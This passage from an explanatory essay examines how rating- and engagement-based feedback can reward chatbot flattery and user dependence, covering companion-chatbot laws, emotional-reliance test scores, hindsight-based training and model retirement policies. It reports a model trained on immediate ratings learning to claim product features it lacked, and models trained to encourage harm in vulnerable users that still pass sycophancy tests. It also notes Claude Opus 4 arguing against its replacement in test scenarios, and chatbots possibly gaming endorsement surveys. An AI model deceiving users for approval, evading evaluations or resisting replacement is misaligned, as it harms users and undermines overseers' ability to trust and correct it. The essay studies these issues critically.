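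Lawsuits and investigations could also reveal how OpenAI uses feedback. In June 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general demanded documents on user engagement, retention and sycophancy, among other subjects. The title of Lyn (2026), *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*, gives the number of states, but the Wall Street Journal passage quoted in Goddard (2026), *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*, does not. Internal records could answer questions that OpenAI's posts about the April 2025 update left open, such as how much weight the company gave to users' ratings and how much the update raised return visits.

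### Laws on companion chatbots

New York and California were early to regulate companion chatbots. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. China has made broader rules on human-like AI services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft in December 2025, and the rules came into force on 15 July 2026.

| Rule | What it requires | Who enforces it |
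|---|---|---|
| New York | A reminder at the start and every three hours that the companion isn't human, and a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts | The attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day |
| California SB 243 | A procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. For known minors, a reminder every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is an AI | People harmed by a violation, who can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
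| China, December 2025 draft | No designing for addiction or to replace human relationships, a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and an easy exit from companion services | The internet regulator and other authorities |

The American reminders are weak protection against dependence. A teenager who matched OpenAI's average of under 15 minutes of use a day would never reach a three-hour reminder, and would see only the one that New York requires at the start. The same is true of someone who opened an app twelve times a day for ten minutes, though that pattern may be more worrying than one long session. New York's reminder is also based on the assumption that people get attached because they forget they are talking to software. Many of GPT-4o's defenders knew it was software, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, advice influenced people just as much when they thought an AI had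 written it.

California lawmakers considered a rule that addressed the problem much more directly. An earlier version of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging more engagement or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals. Lawmakers removed this requirement before passing the bill. It might have been hard to enforce, because a helpful follow-up question also encourages engagement. But it would have applied even if no one at the company had intended the behavior.

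The ban in China's draft depends on what companies intend their designs to do. Feedback can favor dependence without anyone intending it, so a company could truthfully deny having had that goal. The requirement for an easy exit doesn't depend on intent. If a companion pleads with someone to keep them from leaving, a regulator can object without establishing whether the company intended the pleading. The details may change in the final rules.

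In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children and teenagers. The inquiry doesn't by itself require the companies to change their products.

It will be hard to tell whether the American laws reduce dependence, because neither makes companies measure it. SB 243 requires companies to report each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. A rise in referrals could mean that chatbots were detecting more crises, that more people were having them, or that more people were using chatbots.

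### Have chatbots improved under this pressure?

Some models have improved a great deal. GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o, and Grok-4.7 broke Huang and colleagues' rules far less often than Grok-3 did.

Lawsuits and laws can only partly explain why OpenAI reduced flattery in GPT-5. OpenAI released the model in August 2025, before the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, filed their wrongful-death suit later that month. The release also came before the FTC opened its inquiry and before the two American laws took effect. OpenAI may have anticipated legal trouble, since a family had sued Character.AI in October 2024, but the embarrassing update of April 2025 gave it a more immediate reason to reduce flattery.

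The improvements in 2026 are harder to explain, because complaints, lawsuits and new laws were all putting pressure on companies at once. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba still broke the rules often in Huang and colleagues' test. Their developers may have faced less legal and public pressure over how their models behave, or may have had different priorities in training. China's new rules can't explain much here, because they apply to services and not to model weights that anyone can download.

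Better test scores also don't prove that people are less dependent. Companies have a reason to reduce the flattery that journalists and researchers look for. Williams and colleagues trained models to encourage harmful behavior in a few vulnerable users, and common sycophancy tests did not detect the change. A chatbot could do well on those tests and still become harder to leave after months of conversation.

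Researchers could use California's law to separate the effect of break reminders from other pressures. The law requires the reminders for users a company knows are under 18, so researchers could compare heavy users just under 18 with those just over it. Both groups face the same model, competition and news coverage. If the reminders reduce use, it should rise when people turn 18 and stop getting them. Companies have the data for this comparison, but it wouldn't work if they show adults the same reminders.

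## Can the feedback be changed so that it stops rewarding attachment?

Developers can change what they reward without waiting for courts or lawmakers. They can change how they train a model, what can stop its release, what they measure once people are using it, and how they retire it.

### Training on judgments that come later

The simplest change is to give users' ratings less weight, which was enough to make training favor candor in the earlier business-plan example. But a developer that ignored ratings altogether would miss some mistakes. A lower weight in training also doesn't stop a flattering version from winning an A/B test later.

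Developers can also use complaints to decide what to test. For its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI collected conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models, then checked how the new model handled them. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23 percent more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's. OpenAI used the reports to choose the conversations but scored the answers with a separate fact check, so flattering users did not raise the score. However, this method can miss flattering answers because people seldom report them.

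A more ambitious option is to ask for the rating after people know how things turned out. Someone who rates shopping advice on the spot is partly predicting whether they will like the product, and the chatbot has just influenced that prediction. Training on such ratings therefore rewards a chatbot for raising people's hopes. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and some of the bad advice would hurt people, so Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulated the outcomes instead. Their method has five steps:

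1. A language model plays a customer who needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the details of three products, but the customer has to ask.
2. The customer talks with the chatbot, then buys one of the products or nothing.
3. The simulator works out what happens next, for example whether the television really has 8K resolution.
4. Knowing the outcomes, the simulated customer compares two conversations and picks the one with better service.
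5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to behave as it did in the preferred conversation.

Ordinary training on ratings skips the third step, in which the simulator doesn't rely on what the chatbot told the customer. A customer who buys a television because of a false claim that it has 8K resolution still ends up with one that doesn't.

Liang and colleagues scored each purchase by how much it benefited the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. When they trained Llama-2-7B on immediate ratings, satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average benefit was −0.71 because the chatbot had learned to claim features that the products lacked. When they trained it with simulated hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41, but the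 average benefit rose to 0.18. The benefit was still 0.12 when the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating just after the decision (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
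| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, measured by returning the product | 64% | 23% |

With 100 people per group, chance could easily produce the difference in immediate ratings. A developer who compared only those ratings would have had no reason to pick the better chatbot. But the shoppers weren't spending their own money, and they read answers the models had written in advance.

This method would be much harder to apply to attachment. A simulator can look up a television's resolution, but it would have to guess whether someone will be better off after three months of nightly conversations. Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulator still works, because the chatbot can't influence its errors. This is too optimistic if the errors are all in the same direction. For example, a simulator that consistently overestimated the benefits of companionship would reward the chatbot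 for acting as a companion.

Slow harms also require more hindsight. Liang and colleagues show that if each period counts γ times as much as the one before, the share of the possible difference between two chatbots that remains unseen after *N* periods is at most

γ^(*N* + 1).

With an invented γ of 0.9 per week, about a quarter of the possible difference could still be unseen after 12 weeks. It would take 28 weeks to bring the unseen share below 5 percent.

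Hindsight corrects mistaken predictions, but it doesn't help if the chatbot has changed what people want. Liang and colleagues assume in their model that preferences stay fixed. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a warm chatbot made people more interested in AI companionship, so a user might approve of the month in hindsight because they had become attached.

### Tests that can stop a release

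In May 2025, after the failed GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat personality and other behavior problems as reasons to block a launch, even if it couldn't measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, though volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts.

OpenAI published sycophancy scores for GPT-5 in the model's system card in August 2025. In October, it added a test of "emotional reliance," which checks whether a model's responses break the company's rules on unhealthy dependence or attachment.

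A month after the promise, OpenAI reported in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) that both new models had become slightly worse on emotional reliance. It released them anyway and said it was investigating further.

| Model | Emotional-reliance score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August version | 0.688 |
| GPT-5 Instant, October version | 0.986 |
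| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.945 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.785 |

The Instant model's failure rate rose from 1.4 to 5.5 percent. The test uses deliberately difficult conversations, so these aren't failure rates in everyday use. In early A/B measurements, Instant also seemed to have become worse (low statistical confidence), while Thinking had improved (high confidence). OpenAI had made GPT-5.1 Instant more conversational, and it later credited GPT-4o's users with helping to shape GPT-5.1. Those users' influence may have contributed to the decline, but the scores aren't enough to establish that.

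OpenAI didn't publish a threshold for blocking a launch, and the choice of threshold would have decided which models were blocked. A minimum score of 0.9 would have stopped only Thinking, while a rule against doubling the failure rate would have stopped only Instant. Instant would have looked like a great improvement if OpenAI had compared it with the August version instead of the October one.

A developer can't enforce such a rule with A/B tests alone, because the worst responses are rare. Suppose an update doubles the rate of harmful conversations from 1 to 2 in 10,000. The developer would need about 235,000 conversations with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change.

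OpenAI has since made its tests more demanding because models had come close to the maximum score on some earlier ones, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). The company now simulates users who respond to what the model writes over a long conversation, and it checks every response instead of only the last. On these tests, OpenAI reported emotional-reliance scores of 0.945 for GPT-5.1 Instant, 0.952 for GPT-5.2 Instant and 0.992 for GPT-5.3 Instant. The self-harm score fell slightly, from 0.920 for GPT-5.2 Instant to 0.911 for GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI still released GPT-5.3 Instant, noting that undesirable responses had not increased in online trials.

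In August 2026, OpenAI published separate test results for users under 18 for the first time. The next month, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance among teenagers. OpenAI also described "blocking" alignment tests that a model must pass before most staff can use it. The company introduced those tests because of Astra's hacking ability, but they show that it can hold back a model that fails a behavior test.

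No OpenAI launch is publicly known to have been delayed by a poor sycophancy or emotional-reliance score, though the company could have held back a model without announcing it. Outsiders also have to trust the company's own grading. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, legal filings in the Raine case allege that OpenAI's testing of GPT-5 was badly inadequate.

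Even a strict test of this kind would cover only what a model writes, so a chatbot could follow every rule about dependence and still become the only thing a lonely person talks to.

### Asking people three months later

Developers have to measure more than return visits to find out what happens to users. They can report results for heavy users separately, as long as they identify those users from their behavior before the test. Suppose one version turns many moderate users into heavy ones. If developers sorted people after the test, that version's heavy users would include different kinds of people from the other version's, and comparing the two groups would be misleading.

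Longer trials would also help, but developers update their products too often to delay every release by three months. They could instead release an update to most people and keep a small random group on the old version. If more updates followed, the trial would measure their combined effect, which may be more useful for detecting a gradual rise in attachment.

Developers could also test paid breaks, as described earlier. Only some of the users offered money would accept, and those people might be less attached than the rest, so a fair test would compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't. If a quarter accepted, the difference between the groups would be only a quarter of the effect on those who stopped, so the trial would need many participants.

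These measures can disagree with return visits, so the developer needs a rule for deciding which to follow. In an invented example, a developer gives version A of its chatbot to 10,000 random users and version B to another 10,000. After three months, it asks everyone who still uses the chatbot whether they are glad to use it as much as they do.

| Result | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who return on an average day | 33% | 30% |
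| Still using it after three months | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| Still using it and glad | 4,200 | 4,000 |
| Still using it and not glad | 1,800 | 1,000 |

Version A wins on daily return. Version B wins on endorsement among remaining users, 80 percent of whom are glad, compared with 70 percent for A. But as a share of everyone who started, A also wins on endorsement, by 42 to 40 percent. The developer therefore has to decide whether the rule counts people who left. Some may have left because they disliked the chatbot, and others because they had finished what they needed it for. The developer would have to ask them to find out.

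The rule also has to weigh satisfied users against unhappy ones. Version A has 200 more users who are glad and 800 more who aren't. If each glad user counts as 1 and each unhappy user as −*c*, the totals are

A: 4,200 − 1,800*c*

B: 4,000 − 1,000*c*.

Version A is better only if one satisfied user makes up for at least four who wish they used it less (*c* below 0.25), and no A/B test can determine *c*.

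Suppose each group includes 500 people who used the chatbot heavily before the trial, and 200 of those given A are glad, compared with 350 of those given B. This difference of 30 percentage points among heavy users changes the result for all 10,000 people in each group by only 1.5 points. To protect heavy users, a developer could reject any version that lowered their endorsement by more than a set amount, however well everyone else liked it.

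Finally, many people don't answer surveys. If only half of the remaining users replied, and their answers matched the percentages above, the true share of glad users could be from 35 to 85 percent for A and from 40 to 90 percent for B. The developer would have to follow up with those who hadn't replied, or state what it would assume about them. It should settle all of these choices before seeing the results, because otherwise it could pick whichever calculation favored the version it already wanted to release.

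### Retiring a model without rewarding attachment

A better retirement policy would make it easier for people to move on from a model. But a company that keeps a model available because people love it also rewards models for being lovable.

| Policy | How it makes change easier | How it could reward attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Longer notice | People have time to move their work and prepare for the loss | Heavy use or protest may seem able to change the decision |
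| Exportable histories | People can take their notes and conversations elsewhere | The files may help them recreate a companion |
| Continued access | People who depend on the model don't lose it | The best-loved models last longest |
| Preserved weights | The company can reverse a retirement | Supporters may campaign for the model's return |

Notice that a model will be retired works best with a firm date. If a company instead says it will watch usage before deciding, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, the model's supporters have a reason to use it more.

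Letting users export their chat histories mainly helps people who need their notes and past work. It would probably do less for someone grieving a companion, since many GPT-4o users grieved even though they still had their old conversations.

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in preserving old models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models that its own staff use heavily, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise applies whether or not anyone loves a model, so it gives no advantage to models that attract devotion. It also doesn't give users access to the models. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi praised the promise but wrote that much remained to be done to give people practical access to older models.

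Continued access is more expensive because, according to Anthropic, the cost and complexity of offering models rise roughly in proportion to their number. A company that released four models a year and kept each available for five years would have to run 20 at once, compared with four if it kept each for one year.

Anthropic formally retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but made an exception by keeping it available to paying subscribers, and to developers on request. The company explains in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it chose this model partly because it was interesting to study and "beloved by many users." By the company's account, then, users' affection helped keep the model in use. This spared its users a loss, and one exception doesn't amount to selection. But if Anthropic regularly kept its best-loved models and built new ones to resemble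 them, it would be selecting for attachment. The company hasn't promised to keep other models available in this way. Keeping every retired model available for the same extra period would avoid the problem but cost more.

Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them. Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users who valued particular models. The company then published a guide to switching models. Opus 3 wrote that it was "at peace with my own retirement," which might help its users accept the change. But Anthropic also gave Opus 3 a newsletter with weekly essays for at least three months, which might keep readers attached. The company hasn't published evidence of either effect.

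Attachment was only one of Anthropic's reasons for these policies. Another was that, in fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced and sometimes misbehaved when it had no other way to avoid replacement. Notice periods and exportable histories for users wouldn't address that behavior.

### New measures can be gamed too

Every measure proposed here could become a new target. OpenAI found a simple example in HealthBench, its test of medical advice, where longer answers tend to score higher because they have more chances to include something that earns points. Of the five models OpenAI compared, GPT-5.1 gave by far the longest answers and had the highest score, 64.2, before any correction for length. After the correction, it had the lowest, 50.9.

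Endorsement could fail in a similar way. A chatbot might learn to get better survey answers by reminding people of the good times they had shared or telling them how much they had grown. Developers can make this harder by keeping some measures out of training and release decisions and using them only as a check. OpenAI does something similar when it tests whether people can trick Astra into giving harmful help. Half of the test prompts come from an automated attacker that OpenAI didn't use to produce training data. The company could likewise reserve some simulated users for its emotional-reliance tests. But if a company discards every version that fails a reserved test, it will eventually select for passing that test too.

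It is harder to decide whose judgment the measure should represent. In Liang and colleagues' shop, the researchers told each customer what to look for, so everyone could agree on whether a purchase was a mistake. People who talk to a chatbot every night have no such instructions. They may approve of their use today, regret it after a month's break, and approve of it again a week after returning. Their partners or parents may disagree with them throughout.

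At present the developer decides what the feedback rewards, usually by choosing what to measure. It could give users part of that decision by asking them on their first day how much they want to use the chatbot and what for, then comparing versions by how closely people keep to those plans. Users would answer before the chatbot had influenced them. But the measure would count it as a failure if someone signed up for help with spreadsheets and later found real comfort in the conversations.
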